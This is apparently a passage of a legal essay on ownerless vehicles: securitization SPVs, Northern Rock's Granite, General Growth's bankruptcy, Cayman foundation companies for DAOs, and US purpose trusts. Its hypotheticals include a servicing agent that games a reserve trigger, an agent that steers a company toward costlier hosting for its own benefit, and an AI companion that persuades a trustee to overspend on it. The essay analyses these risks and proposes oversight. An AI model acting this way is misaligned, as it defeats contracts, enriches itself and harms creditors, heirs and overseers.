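Banks have sometimes rescued their SPVs when they had no legal duty to do so. The rating agency Moody's listed 14 notable cases between 1989 and 1996, and a later study found 17 cases at ten banks. A bank that lets investors lose money may find it hard to sell them the next batch of notes. It cannot promise a rescue in writing, though, because a written promise would suggest that it never really sold the loans.

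Gorton and Souleles tested whether investors rely on these unwritten promises. They found that investors demanded higher interest on credit card notes from riskier banks, even after the study controlled for the quality of the underlying debts. The bank's health should matter less if investors expected to be repaid only from the pool. Some of the difference may arise because a failing bank could also be bad at collecting the debts. Still, the result fits the idea that the interest investors demanded depended partly on what they expected the bank's managers to decide in a crisis.

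### Accounting for a company on autopilot

Accountants have to decide whether Harbour should include Pier's loans and debts in its own accounts. They normally combine a parent company's accounts with those of the companies it controls, which is called consolidation. They usually judge control by who holds the votes, but votes at Pier decide almost nothing.

In the period that Gorton and Souleles describe, American rules gave banks a reason to automate their SPVs. A bank could leave a qualifying SPV's debts out of its own accounts if the SPV held only passive assets and its founding documents specified everything it could do. The SPV could sell its loans only as an automatic response to certain events.

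The international rule, issued in 1998, was stricter. IAS Plus' *SIC-12*, an accounting website's summary of the rule, explains that a company had to consolidate an SPV if it controlled the SPV in substance. Accountants say that an SPV runs on autopilot when its creator has fixed its decisions in advance. Under SIC-12, setting up the autopilot could give the creator control, even if it never gave another instruction. Accountants also asked whose business the SPV served and who took most of its benefits and risks.

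These signs can point to different companies. IAS Plus' *IAS 27 — Relinquishment of control* describes an SPV whose creator had already made every necessary decision before most of the risky equity-like stake went to somebody else. Suppose Harbour sells its $5 million loan to a hedge fund. Harbour wrote the rules, but the fund now collects the surplus, so it is hard to say which of them controls Pier. The IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 10 and 12 effects analysis* acknowledges that companies did not always apply the old accounting rules consistently.

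IFRS 10 replaced SIC-12 from 2013. It uses control as the single test, and an investor controls an entity only if it has power over the entity, receives returns that vary with the entity's results, and can use its power to affect those returns (IAS Plus, 2011).

For Pier, that means looking for the few decisions the contract left open. The most important is probably what to do about borrowers who stop paying, which Harbour decides as servicer. Harbour also takes the surplus and the first losses. Under IFRS 10, it would probably have to consolidate Pier as a subsidiary, although it owns none of the shares.

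### Granite and its charity

The British mortgage bank Northern Rock ran a far larger version of this structure, called Granite. At the end of 2006 the Granite trust held £46.6 billion of mortgages. Granite Master Issuer's *Prospectus Supplement* (2007), a draft dated 5 September 2007, describes who owned the company that issued the notes. The issuer belonged to a company called Funding 2, which belonged to another called Holdings. A company in the Law Debenture group, a professional provider of trustees and directors, held the shares of Holdings on trust for charitable institutions.

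The issuer had no employees and three directors. One was Northern Rock's treasury director. The other two were Law Debenture companies, and their director was a third Law Debenture company. Three people acted for that third company. The issuer paid £6,000 a year for its directors, office, secretary and bookkeeping, and £3,000 more each time it issued notes. Northern Rock sold the mortgages to Granite, collected the payments, managed the cash and held the bank accounts.

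Granite also had a way to dispose of debts it could not pay. If the note trustee or someone acting for it had sold all the assets and investors were still owed money, another SPV could take over all the notes for no more than a nominal sum. The investors would then have had no further right to interest or repayment.

The draft prospectus named the Down's Syndrome Northeast Association as the beneficiary of any income that Holdings received, though Holdings could choose other charitable purposes. Under the terms quoted in Tax Research UK's *Northern Rock ten years on* (2017), the charities would receive only what remained after Holdings had paid its expenses. The association seems to have known nothing about this. In a statement that Tax Research UK reproduced, it told its supporters it was investigating why its name appeared in the trust without its consent. It had received nothing from Northern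 Rock except the proceeds of a staff collection in 2001.

That was embarrassing, but Granite was still supervised. Unlike a pure purpose trust, it had investors with billions at stake and a note trustee to act for them, so nobody needed the charity to enforce anything. The charitable trust existed to keep the shares out of Northern Rock's hands.

A few days after the date of the draft prospectus, depositors began queuing to withdraw their money from Northern Rock. The government nationalised the bank in February 2008, and members of Parliament wanted to know whether it had also acquired Granite. The minister Lord Davies told the House of Lords that Northern Rock had no shares in Granite, according to the official record of Parliament (Hansard, *Banking (Special Provisions) Bill*, 2008).

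A week later, in Hansard's *Northern Rock* (2008), Lord Newby asked "Who is the real owner of Granite?" Davies replied that Northern Rock controlled Granite, because Granite could not function without buying Northern Rock's mortgages. He also confirmed that Granite appeared in the group's accounts. But the government had not acquired Granite, and the bondholders bore its risks.

This sounded evasive, and Davies did not explain it well, but it was consistent. According to Granite's accounts, quoted by BBC News, the company had to follow Northern Rock's policies although the bank did not have most of the votes. Accounting control did not make Northern Rock Granite's legal owner or responsible for its debts. Some of the criticism in Parliament was also unfair. One member called Granite an asset-stripping operation, but Rachel Evans replied in the *International Financial Law Review* that British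 regulators forbade banks from picking their best loans for such deals.

Granite's rules covered what would happen if Northern Rock stopped supplying mortgages, but the bank's managers decided whether to stop. Davies said the new management would choose between keeping the arrangement and letting it run off. A newspaper report quoted by Tax Research UK says the new managers took advice from Credit Suisse and let it run off. At that point the programme was worth £35.5 billion.

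Euromoney's *Credit market round up granite crumbles* explains that the managers let the bank's own share of the mortgage pool fall below 8.75%. This triggered a clause that turned Granite into a static pool, which would repay investors as the old mortgages ended. Some investors faced a longer wait for their money, and the market price of even the top-rated notes fell. The contract worked as written, but the programme ended because of a decision by people who owned no part of Granite.

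In 2015–16, UK Asset Resolution, a state-owned company, sold mortgages and loans with a nominal value of £13.3 billion. Granite's mortgages made up 91% of the portfolio's value. The National Audit Office's *The £13 billion sale of former Northern Rock assets* (2022) reports that the sale reduced government debt by £13 billion but brought taxpayers only £5.5 billion in cash. The difference suggests that the public accounts had been counting Granite's bonds as government debt, regardless of who held its shares.

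### The managers General Growth replaced

General Growth Properties owned or managed more than 200 American shopping centres through about 750 subsidiaries and affiliates. Many of the malls belonged to separate SPVs, so that a lender to one mall would not suffer if another got into trouble. General Growth owned these SPVs directly or indirectly, so they were not orphans, and their lenders relied on independent managers instead.

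Under some of the SPVs' operating agreements, a company could file for bankruptcy only with the written consent of all its managers, including two independent ones. An independent manager had to be a "natural person" with no other ties to the group and, as far as the law allowed, had to consider only the interests of the company, including its creditors. A firm called Corporation Service Company supplied at least two people who did not appear to know much about real estate and who between them served on the boards of more than 150 of these SPVs.

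The credit crisis of 2008 stopped General Growth from refinancing its debts. Its malls were still making money, but the group owed billions that would soon fall due. In April 2009 it put 388 of its companies into bankruptcy, including many SPVs whose own loans had a year or more to run. Before the filings, it had replaced the independent managers of some SPVs with two people experienced in restructuring, and the dismissed managers found out only afterward.

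Several lenders asked the bankruptcy court in New York to throw out some of the cases. One lender's representative testified that the independent managers were meant to prevent a filing. Judge Allan Gropper refused the lenders' request in *In re General Growth Properties, Inc* (2009). The SPVs' documents did not forbid dismissing independent managers, though he called the dismissals "admittedly surreptitious". The lenders were also mistaken if they thought a manager could sit on a board only to vote against filing on their behalf. Under Delaware law, the managers of a solvent company owe their duties to the company and, ordinarily, its shareholders. Where the original independent managers were still in place, they too voted to file.

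The SPVs partly worked. Gropper stressed that nobody had combined their assets and debts, so each lender still had its claim on its own mall. But the lenders had expected the independent managers to act as predictably as a contract term, and the managers turned out to have discretion and an owner who could replace them.

Pier has no parent that needs its cash, so General Growth's main reason for filing for bankruptcy does not apply. The share trustee can probably still vote to replace Ben, but choosing directors who wanted to bankrupt Pier would not benefit the charity. If Pier became insolvent, Ben would have to consider its creditors' interests, and limited recourse clauses exist partly to prevent this.

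### An AI agent as servicer

Collecting loans is the easiest job to give to software. An AI agent could remind borrowers to pay, answer their questions and offer more time to someone who has lost a job. If Harbour uses an agent for this, Harbour is still the servicer and still liable under its contract with Pier. The agent could not be the servicer, because it is not a legal person.

The servicer also has much of the remaining discretion. Suppose Pier copies a rule from Granite's draft prospectus that requires it to build up a larger reserve if loans more than 90 days late exceed 2% of the pool. Here, that money would come out of Harbour's surplus. Harbour tells its agent to keep late payments low. Loans worth $3 million are now 85 days late, so the agent offers all those borrowers a new payment schedule under which they are no longer late.

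Some of the borrowers will recover and pay in full. But the trigger is never reached, so Harbour receives its surplus, and the junior noteholders go without a reserve they may soon need. Human staff could do the same, but they would have to work through the borrowers one at a time, and somebody might ask why. An agent could finish in an afternoon without anyone at Harbour deciding to avoid the trigger.

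Pier's contract should therefore limit how many loans the servicer may reschedule and require Harbour to report those loans separately. Ben's firm could use its own agent to look for suspicious patterns in the reports. A director whose services cost a share of £6,000 a year will not read thousands of loan files, so software may be more useful for checking the servicer than for replacing it.

### An AI agent in place of the contract

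A more ambitious founder might let an agent decide which loans Pier buys and sells. Pier would then no longer be the kind of company that Gorton and Souleles described, because it would have decisions to make every day.

Investors can read a waterfall before they buy a note, but they cannot check in advance what an agent will decide in three years, especially if its supplier keeps updating it. They would have to judge the agent as they would a fund manager, and would probably want higher interest for the extra risk.

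Tax could also be a problem. In one common American structure, investors pay the tax instead of the trust, but only if the trustee has no power to vary the investments. An agent that traded loans on the trustee's behalf could put this tax treatment at risk.

The agent would also affect whether Pier belonged in Harbour's accounts. If Harbour supplied the program, could alter its instructions and still took the surplus, it would have considerable power over Pier's returns. An auditor would then have more reason to include Pier than when the contract fixed everything.

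Some SPVs already trade loans and hire a company to choose them. Pier could do the same and let that company use the agent. Investors could then sue the company if it bought loans that the contract did not allow. If a clause instead told Pier's directors to follow the agent, its instructions would be binding, but no manager would be responsible for them.

An agent might be more useful for filling gaps in the contract. Granite planned to issue notes that could run until 2054, with interest linked to LIBOR, a rate at which banks lent to each other. Under the draft prospectus, if the Reuters page that displayed LIBOR disappeared, the issuer would choose another source with the note trustee's approval. But banks stopped setting dollar LIBOR altogether in 2023, so notes like these would have needed a different rate.

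An agent could work out what each possible replacement would cost every class of investors, but any choice would still move money from some people to others. If the contract did not settle the matter, either the issuer and the note trustee or the investors would have to agree to the change.

### What directors and trustees still have to do

Pier's directors approve the purchase of the loans, the issue of the notes and the servicing contract. After that, Ben may only have to approve the accounts once a year and sign an occasional amendment. If Harbour goes out of business, he and the note trustee will need to find another servicer quickly.

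The decision to file for bankruptcy is the least suited to a binding instruction. If Pier uses a clause like General Growth's, a filing needs a human's written consent. A clause requiring Ben to vote as a program directed would face the objection Gropper made to the lenders, because Ben has to consider the company's interests when he votes. The program could still give him a forecast of Pier's cash, which he would have good reason to consider.

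If an agent directed Pier to pay Harbour before the junior noteholders, Ben should stop the payment and tell the note trustee, because the contract fixes the order of payments.

The note trustee faces its hardest decisions when money runs short. It may have to choose between selling the car loans at a bad price and waiting for borrowers to recover. Senior and junior investors will prefer different options, and their contract may let them vote on which to take. An agent can estimate how much money each option would bring in, but the trustee must be able to show that it used its powers properly.

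The share trustee has much less to do. Its main task is to refuse if Harbour asks it to vote Ben off the board for being difficult. Once Pier has collected the last car loan and paid its debts, the directors can close the company, and the share trustee gives whatever is left of the $1,000 a year to charity.

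## The Cayman foundation company as a legal body for DAOs and AI agents

Pier Ltd needs a charitable trust because somebody has to hold its shares. The Cayman Islands removed that need in 2017 by creating the foundation company, which can carry on without shareholders or any other members. *The Broadening Appeal Of Cayman Islands' Foundation Companies* (2026), by the offshore law firm Maples Group, recommends it as an orphan vehicle for this reason, and also as an alternative to a family trust. It is best known as the legal body for projects that people run by voting on a blockchain, and one Cayman lawyer has also proposed using it for AI agents.

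### A company that can lose its members

Under the Cayman Islands' *Foundation Companies Act (2025 Revision)*, a foundation company's constitution consists of its memorandum and articles. The memorandum describes the company's objects, bans dividends to members and provides for any assets left over when the company closes. The articles contain the internal rules. The objects need not benefit anybody, so Ana could set up a foundation company just to keep her cataloguing program running, which Swiss law might not allow.

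The members can then leave if the memorandum permits it and the company still has at least one supervisor. The model constitution attached to the Act already contains the one clause needed. Their departure does not affect the company's existence or powers, but once the last member has gone, the company can admit new ones only if its constitution expressly allows it. To achieve the same result with an LLC, Bayern needed a disputed reading of American statutes, and a fallback in which two companies own each other.

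A supervisor is anyone, other than a member, to whom the constitution guarantees a vote at general meetings, even if that person has no duty to supervise anything. Unless the constitution forbids it, a supervisor can also be a director. Ben could therefore be the only director and the only supervisor, with no separate supervisor to oversee him.

The model constitution is stricter, requiring two directors and, after the founder's death, two supervisors who are not directors. Each supervisor can choose a successor, so the role can stay filled for generations.

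But the model form also gives a living founder a great deal of power. Ana could appoint and dismiss the directors and supervisors, wind the company up and keep whatever was left, and she could use these powers for her own benefit. Until she dies or gives up these powers, the company has someone who looks very much like an owner.

A foundation company may also be able to acquire owners later. Reforms described on the legal news site Mondaq allow a foundation company to convert into an ordinary exempted company by special resolution. Under the model constitution, a two-thirds majority at a general meeting can pass such a resolution, so a founder who wants the company to stay ownerless needs to consider who will hold those votes.

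The secretary must be authorised to provide company management services in Cayman, and is the only office-holder who needs a licence or permit under the Act. The company's registered office is at the secretary's address. An ordinary company's secretary may do little more than keep the minutes, but a foundation company may not accept a gift until its secretary has notified it that there appears to be no objection under the laws on money laundering and terrorism. A secretary who fails to keep proper records of these checks can go to prison for up to five years. A secretary who wants to leave stays in office until a qualified replacement takes over and the Registrar has been told.

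### Who can enforce the duties

Suppose Ana moves the map archive into a foundation company called Atlas, with Ben and Emil as directors and Clara as supervisor. A STAR trust for a purpose must have an enforcer with a duty to act. Atlas, by contrast, has no duty to carry out its objects unless its memorandum expressly creates one and provides for people who can sue to enforce it. If Ana leaves that clause out, nobody can sue Atlas for neglecting the maps, even though it exists to preserve them.

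The directors still owe duties to Atlas. An "interested person" can demand accounts and explanations from them, and can sue them in Atlas's name whenever a shareholder of an ordinary company could do the same. Interested persons include members, supervisors, people with a right to become either, and anyone else the constitution declares to be interested. Beneficiaries have these rights only if the constitution grants them. Ana can change most of these rules, but if she doesn't, Clara is the person most likely to hold Ben and Emil to account.

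The Grand Court can step in when Atlas has no functioning directors. If Atlas has no directors, or its directors "are not dealing with its business", and nobody has used the constitution to fix the problem, the directors and officers have a duty to apply to the court. Clara may also apply, as may the secretary unless the constitution prevents it. The court can appoint or remove directors, change the rules for appointing them, or wind the company up.

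This is a better safeguard than the STAR trust's 30-day rule, which relies on the trustee to report that nobody is watching the trustee. The secretary is a licensed outsider with a professional reputation to protect. But if Atlas loses its supervisor instead of its directors, people may apply to the court but are not required to. The Act also gives no public authority the kind of routine oversight that Swiss foundations are under.

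### DAOs without a legal body

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly. It can also store programs, called smart contracts, which run when their conditions are met. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, uses smart contracts to hold money and count votes. People usually get votes by holding tokens, which they can buy, and more tokens give them more votes. Despite the word "autonomous", a DAO need not involve any AI.

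A DAO has no legal personality of its own. Carey Olsen's *Cayman Islands Foundation Companies for DAOs, Defi and NFTs* (2022) advises that almost every such project will need a legal entity to take formal legal steps on its behalf. These steps include signing a contract with an auditor and opening a bank account.

Liability is the more urgent problem. Matsumura and Hopkins, in *The Legal Landscape for DAOs*, describe two early Californian cases. In the first, a phishing attack cost users of bZx DAO $1.7 million, and a federal court accepted that every token-holder could plausibly be a partner in the DAO. In the second, the American commodities regulator sued bZx's successor, Ooki DAO, and delivered the court papers by posting them on the DAO's discussion forums. Nobody appeared for Ooki, and in 2023 the court imposed a penalty of more than $630,000 and ordered its website taken down.

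The next case involved a much larger organisation, Lido DAO. In 2023, Andrew Samuels bought about 132 tokens issued by Lido and lost money on them. Lido runs a staking service, which pools customers' cryptocurrency and puts it up as collateral for the right to verify transactions in return for a reward. According to Samuels, Lido had more than $30 billion staked at once and kept 5% of the rewards. He sued Lido and four investment firms that had bought large numbers of the tokens, arguing that the tokens were unregistered securities.

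In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), a company called Dolphin CL argued that nobody could sue Lido because it was just autonomous software. The US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this. Judge Vince Chhabria noted that Lido allegedly made decisions by vote, kept a treasury and had more than 70 employees, and called these "the actions of an entity run by people".

Under California law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership even if they never meant to, and each partner is liable for what the partnership does. Chhabria let the claims against Lido and three of the investment firms go ahead, but dismissed the claim against the fourth, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had alleged too little about its part in running Lido.

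At this stage of a lawsuit a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Chhabria decided only that Samuels had alleged enough for the case to continue. *Cayman Islands emerges as global hub for Web3 foundations* (2025), by the industry body Cayman Finance, overstates the decision by reporting that the judge ruled Lido to be a general partnership.

Even so, token-holders had reason to worry, because Chhabria left open whether the partners were just the founders or everyone who held a token. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, points out that somebody who becomes a partner by buying tokens on an exchange could take on potentially unlimited liability for the organisation's earlier actions.

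A foundation company reduces this risk because it is a legal person with its own debts, and the token-holders need not be its members. But it has to carry on the business itself. Lido's founders had incorporated companies to run a website, but those companies stated in their documents that they did not control Lido. If Atlas only owned a trademark while the token-holders ran the archive, a court could still find that the token-holders were partners.

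### How many there are

The register held 790 foundation companies at the end of 2023 and more than 1,300 a year later, according to Cayman Finance's 2025 article. At least 17 of them had more than $100 million each. Cayman Finance put the foundations' total assets at about $10 billion.

Growth then slowed, with 590 new registrations in 2024 and 475 in 2025, according to Cayman Finance's *Cayman company and partnership registrations reach record levels* (2026). Cayman Finance counted more than 1,660 foundations on the register in February 2026, about 90% of them foundation companies. The monthly figures in the Cayman Islands General Registry's *Statistics* are consistent with these figures, showing 438 foundations registered between January and October 2025.

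Cayman Finance links the demand from DAOs to the Lido ruling, but the earlier cases and the growth of the crypto industry probably mattered more. Chhabria gave the ruling in mid-November 2024, when most of the record year was over, and registrations fell the year after. The registration figures also include foundation companies that wealthy families set up to pass on their property.

### From a vote to a signature

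Suppose Ana now gives voting tokens to the people who scan and describe maps for the archive. The votes take place on a blockchain, but Northgate wants a signed contract and a payment. Mourant's *Cayman Islands foundation companies* offers to draft documents that link a DAO's wishes to the company's activities. For Atlas, that could work like this:

1. The memorandum makes preserving old maps the company's object and lets the company exist without members.
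2. The articles define a valid vote, for example one that stays open for seven days on a named smart contract, with at least 100,000 tokens voting and a majority in favour.
3. The bylaws require the directors to carry out every valid vote within 14 days, and list the grounds on which they may refuse.
4. Ana gives up her membership and her powers as founder.

The token-holders vote 180,000 to 60,000 to pay Northgate $50,000 for a year's storage. Ben and Emil check the count and the wording, sign the contract and release the money. The vote is a binding instruction, but people made the decision and the program only counted their votes.

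Bylaws are a separate set of rules that rank below the constitution. The Act requires directors to follow them only so far as this is possible and consistent with the constitution and the law, and only if the company can meet the resulting liabilities. Ben and Emil could therefore refuse to pay somebody under international sanctions, to buy a football club, or to sign a $5 million contract when Atlas has $1 million. They could not refuse just because they disagreed with the vote.

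These exceptions are useful only if the directors can stop the payment. Suppose Atlas keeps $2 million in a smart contract that pays out as soon as a vote passes. Atlas owes $300,000 next month, but the token-holders vote to give $1.9 million to another archive, which leaves it unable to pay its debts. A director who knowingly and wilfully permits such a payment can go to prison for up to five years. Ben might reply that he could not have prevented it, but a court could ask why he had agreed to be a director on those terms.

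A common precaution is a multisignature wallet, which releases money only when several people approve with their own digital keys. The Cayman lawyer Jason Ta describes arrangements in *Fintech 2025* that also let the DAO veto the appointment of a key-holder, or revoke the powers of one who misuses them (Ta, 2025). In *Fintech 2026*, Ta adds that projects increasingly write down who can pause the software, who can upgrade it and who speaks for the project in an emergency (Ta, 2026). Atlas should write down these roles too, because in a crisis whoever can pause the payments may matter more than either director.

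If the token-holders had an unconditional right to vote at Atlas's general meetings, they would be supervisors, and Atlas would have to keep a register of their names and addresses. Ana could instead declare them interested persons, which would let them sue careless directors, but Atlas would then have to make sure that they gave the secretary any information about the company that she reasonably needed for money-laundering checks. Neither duty suits thousands of people who know each other only by their crypto wallet addresses. So the token-holders will probably direct the company without being able to enforce their own votes, and they will have to rely on Clara.

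The Cayman Act is a general law that does not mention blockchains or tokens, so whoever drafts a foundation company's constitution has to link the company to them. Abu Dhabi, by contrast, adopted rules specifically for blockchain foundations in 2023. Speakers on a panel reported by Cayman Finance discussed whether Cayman should pass its own DAO law, as Wyoming and the Marshall Islands have. Most were content with the existing law for now.

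### Ta's "AI-Driven Entity"

By 2025, software agents were managing crypto wallets and trading without a person approving each step. Ta expected them to start managing pools of assets and even running blockchain networks. This raises the question of who owns the assets and who is party to the contracts. Ta argues that an AI has no legal personality, so it can act only as the agent or extension of somebody who has it. Ta therefore recommends setting up a company, called an AI-Driven Entity, to be the AI's principal, and describes the Cayman foundation company as a particularly effective form for one.

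Ta has developed legal structures for blockchain projects, according to the author's note in *Fintech 2026*, and Ta's firm, Travers Thorp Alberga, says it created the first foundation companies for DAOs. That experience makes the practical advice worth reading, but a lawyer who sells these structures is likely to emphasize their advantages.

Ta claims that the Cayman foundation company has four advantages. It can sign contracts and deal with banks. It has no shareholders, so its founders can adapt its governance to decisions by an AI. It can comply with rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. It can also be tax resident in Cayman and hold assets with a clear legal title.

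An ordinary Cayman company could do nearly all of this. The foundation company differs only in that it can operate without shareholders, and this helps less than Ta suggests. Shareholders do not usually stop a board from using an AI agent, but they can replace the board if they dislike the results. Having no shareholders therefore makes the agent's position more secure but gives it no new legal power.

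A company can be a director of a Cayman company, but Ta maintains that a human being who bears responsibility must ultimately represent the corporate director. The Foundation Companies Act has no such express rule, and its model articles allow for corporate directors. If Ana appointed an American LLC with no members as Atlas's only director, as in the scheme for a Panamanian council, the Act's text would not obviously forbid it. On Ta's view, a person would still have to represent the LLC and bear responsibility. The secretary would probably want to know who that was before accepting any money for Atlas.

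The suggested uses are fairly cautious. An agent could trade within limits that people had approved in advance, look for suspicious transactions or draft proposals for a DAO to vote on. Ta wants a human or corporate representative to oversee the agent and validate key decisions. Atlas could let its agent pay any bill under $5,000, but require Ben's approval for bills up to $50,000 and both directors' approval above that. In these uses the agent advises and does some routine work, which the law already allows.

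Public examples of a foundation company set up for an AI agent are hard to find, even in 2026.

### The comparison with an investment manager

Ta compares the AI-Driven Entity to the SPVs used for investment funds and structured finance. These SPVs often delegate decisions about what to buy and sell to a regulated manager, while their directors approve the strategy and supervise. An AI agent could take the manager's place.

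The comparison is useful because it shows that a company's directors can lawfully delegate most decisions. But if an investment firm loses $500,000 of Atlas's money by ignoring the agreed limits, Atlas can sue it for breach of contract and complain to its regulator, which may take away its licence. If an AI agent causes the same loss, Atlas has nobody to sue except perhaps the software's supplier, whose standard terms may exclude most losses.

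Ta accepts much of this, including that an AI cannot be held directly accountable, that its autonomy calls for human oversight, and that no licensing system covers its decisions. Ta suggests that regulators may need to require clear audit trails and explainable decisions, and to employ technical staff who can test an AI's code.

The comparison also holds only if somebody is watching the directors. A fund has investors who read its reports and want their money back, and a securitization has a note trustee. Atlas may have only Clara watching. If Ben and Emil stop checking the agent, nobody loses money personally, so nobody has much reason to notice.

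An agent can also be harder to dismiss than a fund manager. A fund can replace a poor manager and keep the same investments, but if Ana wrote into the memorandum that Atlas exists to run one particular agent, the directors could not dismiss that agent without defeating the company's object. As in Switzerland, she would do better to make the maps the object.

Atlas could avoid most of these problems by hiring a licensed firm that uses the agent, which is the arrangement Tracz considered for trustees. But then Atlas would be an ordinary client of an investment firm, and there would be little reason to call it an AI-Driven Entity.

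### When the bylaws require directors to obey an agent

A founder who wants the agent to do more than advise could replace the token-holders' vote with the agent's output. The bylaws would require Ben and Emil to carry out whatever the agent decided, subject to the same statutory exceptions.

One day the agent directs Atlas to move its files to a new host that costs three times as much as Northgate but also runs the agent faster. Atlas can afford it, no law forbids it, and storing maps is within the company's objects. None of the exceptions seems to apply, yet the move would mainly benefit the agent.

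Ben's best argument comes from the model articles, which require directors to act at all times in the interests of the company and its objects. The articles are part of the constitution, and the bylaws bind only where they are consistent with it. If the move would harm the archive, he can argue that the articles override the bylaws. Ana could weaken his argument by leaving that article out or by putting the duty to obey the agent in the articles themselves. Ben would then have to rely on a director's duties under general company law, which Ta describes as fiduciary duties and a duty of care and skill. A court would probably be reluctant to hold that a founder had removed those duties completely through the company's constitution.

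A binding instruction to a foundation company's directors is therefore weaker than it appears, and Ana should want this limit. She could make it clearer by listing conflicts of interest as a ground on which directors may refuse an instruction, including any decision that affects the agent's own supplier or host.

Ana should be even more careful about changes to the constitution. The Act lets a founder give almost anyone the power to alter the memorandum, and lets her choose the process for using it. Ana could require the agent's approval for every change. If the agent later became unreliable, the directors might be unable to remove the clause that protected it. The court can rewrite a constitution whose objects have become impossible, unlawful or obsolete, but preserving maps would not become any of these just because the agent wasted money on expensive hosting.

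Software cannot hold any of the offices. A supervisor has to be a person, with a name and address for the register, and the secretary needs a licence or permit. If Ben and Emil just forward the agent's instructions for years, Clara could tell the Grand Court that they are not dealing with the company's business and ask it to appoint others. They would reply that they had delegated the work, which directors may do. The court would have to look at what they had checked, and the same evidence would matter if somebody sued them for carelessness.

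### Naming a beneficial owner

Atlas must also report its beneficial owners, because the Cayman Islands' Beneficial Ownership Transparency Act applies to foundation companies. Atlas has no shareholders to name, so the most likely candidates are the people who control it. Clara might qualify because she has the only vote at general meetings, and so might a token-holder with enough votes to direct the company alone. If the agent makes the decisions, Atlas should also consider whoever can rewrite the agent's instructions, as with a STAR trust. If nobody else qualifies, the obvious people to name are Ben and Emil, because they manage the company.

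## Purpose trusts in the United States: AI companions and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Cayman law requires a trust corporation for a STAR trust and a qualified secretary for a foundation company. Most American states require neither for a private purpose trust. The settlor can sign a trust document and hand the money to a friend. In many states, however, the trust cannot last forever.

### Section 409 and its time limit

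American courts inherited the English objection to trusts that nobody can enforce, along with its exceptions for graves and pets. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law from 2000, provided for someone to enforce such trusts. The Code is in effect in 36 states, according to Jotwell, a website where law professors review new scholarship.

Section 408 of the Code deals with trusts for animals. Section 409 deals with other private purposes, and it has four main rules:

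- The trust is valid without a definite beneficiary, and the settlor can even leave the trustee to choose the purpose.
- Nobody can enforce the trust for more than 21 years. The Code prints this number in brackets, so each state can substitute its own.
- The trust document can appoint an enforcer. If it doesn't, the court can appoint one.
- The trustee may spend the money only on the purpose. If a court finds that the trust has more than the purpose needs, the surplus goes back to the settlor or the settlor's successors, unless the document sends it elsewhere.

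The 21-year limit comes from the old rule against perpetuities, which allowed a trust to last for roughly the lifetime of someone already living plus 21 years. A purpose has no lifetime, so only the 21 years are left.

Ana probably wouldn't need section 409 for the map archive. An archive open to the public is likely to be charitable, and a charitable trust can last indefinitely. The section is more useful for purposes that mainly matter to the settlor, such as maintaining a vintage racing car.

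Section 3556 of title 12 of the Delaware Code allows purpose trusts without the 21-year limit. Delaware also no longer limits how long a trust can hold property other than land. A Delaware purpose trust can therefore own shares in a company forever, and its founding document can specify who may enforce it.

### Crawford on what the beneficiary was for

Crawford argues that the beneficiary principle was a way to ensure that someone with a legal claim could monitor the trustee, rather than a unified theory of human flourishing. A state can provide a monitor in some other way. On this view, the spread of purpose trusts under these statutes is a systematic response to real limits in the old rule, not a retreat from it.

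This fits Sir William Grant's reasoning in 1804, though an appointed enforcer usually has less at stake than a beneficiary. Crawford has a related worry that shifting the law from protecting beneficiaries to carrying out settlors' wishes leaves fewer people with rights and gives trustees more discretion. The shift also makes it easier for the wealthy to tie up money that might have done more good elsewhere.

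Crawford treats a trust to maintain an AI companion forever as the limiting case. Like an AI companion, a dog isn't a legal person, but a vet can examine it and say whether the trustee is feeding it. People may disagree about whether a companion program has any welfare to look after.

Crawford proposes renaming and reclassifying purpose trusts. The law would also give trustees heavier fiduciary duties, subject them to more oversight, and limit how long a trust could last and how much wealth it could tie up.

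### A trust for Felix's companion

Suppose Felix, now a widower, talks every evening to a companion program called Iris. He leaves $600,000 in trust under section 409 to keep Iris running after his death, with the memory of their conversations intact. Ben is the trustee and Emil is the enforcer. Felix's daughter Greta inherits everything else.

Running Iris costs $12,000 a year. Leaving aside inflation and investment returns, 21 years would cost $252,000, so the trust has $348,000 more than it needs. A court could send that surplus to Greta.

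A month after the funeral, Iris messages Ben, asking to move to a larger model that costs $28,000 a year. It explains that this model would preserve Felix's way of talking more faithfully. Ben finds this reasonable and agrees. Twenty-one years at that price cost $588,000, so the surplus has shrunk to $12,000.

Emil reads the accounts each January and sees that all the money was spent on Iris, as Felix wanted. If he asks the program whether Ben is looking after it properly, it will probably say yes. The software company is pleased to have sold a more expensive service. The Attorney General has no role because the trust isn't charitable.

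That leaves Greta, who has lost $336,000 and so has a strong reason to complain. She could ask a court to find that the cheaper model was enough and that the trust holds a surplus, but only if she knows that the trust exists. Crawford (2026) notes in *Fiduciary Governance Without Beneficiaries* that silent trusts, which withhold information from beneficiaries, and administration through proxies both reduce what beneficiaries know and how much courts see. Felix's trust has no beneficiary to inform, and he may have been too embarrassed to tell Greta about it. He could also have directed any surplus to a charity, in which case she would gain nothing by going to court.

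Unlike a pet, an AI companion can complain. If Ben stopped paying for storage, Iris could write to Emil the same day, whereas a neglected dog depends on somebody noticing. Section 408 helps by letting anyone interested in an animal's welfare ask the court to appoint or replace an enforcer. Section 409 has no such provision. Emil would hear quickly about a trustee who spent too little on Iris, but Iris would have no reason to report overspending.

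The next message asks Ben to give $5,000 to the choir Felix sang in. Felix might well have approved, but section 409 limits the money to its intended use, and the choir isn't part of maintaining Iris. The choir's name stands out in the accounts, so Emil is more likely to catch this payment than the spending on the larger model, which cost the trust far more but looked like ordinary upkeep.

Felix could have prevented most of this with a few sentences in the trust document that set a yearly budget, required Ben to send Greta the accounts, and instructed him to treat the program's requests as information. Ben would still read the requests, since the program may detect a failing server before he does, but he would need a reason of his own to pay.

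Some of Crawford's proposals would add little here, because section 409 already has a time limit and its surplus rule works as a rough cap on resources if somebody goes to court. Those proposals would matter more in Delaware, where Felix could have left $20 million to Iris with no end date. Closer oversight would help in either place, because the existing rules depend on somebody who knows about the trust and wants to object.

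### Anthropic's trust and its one share

A limit on how much money a trust can hold would not constrain a trust that has power but almost no wealth. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, owns a single share in Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. The share pays nothing, but it lets the trustees elect most of the board.

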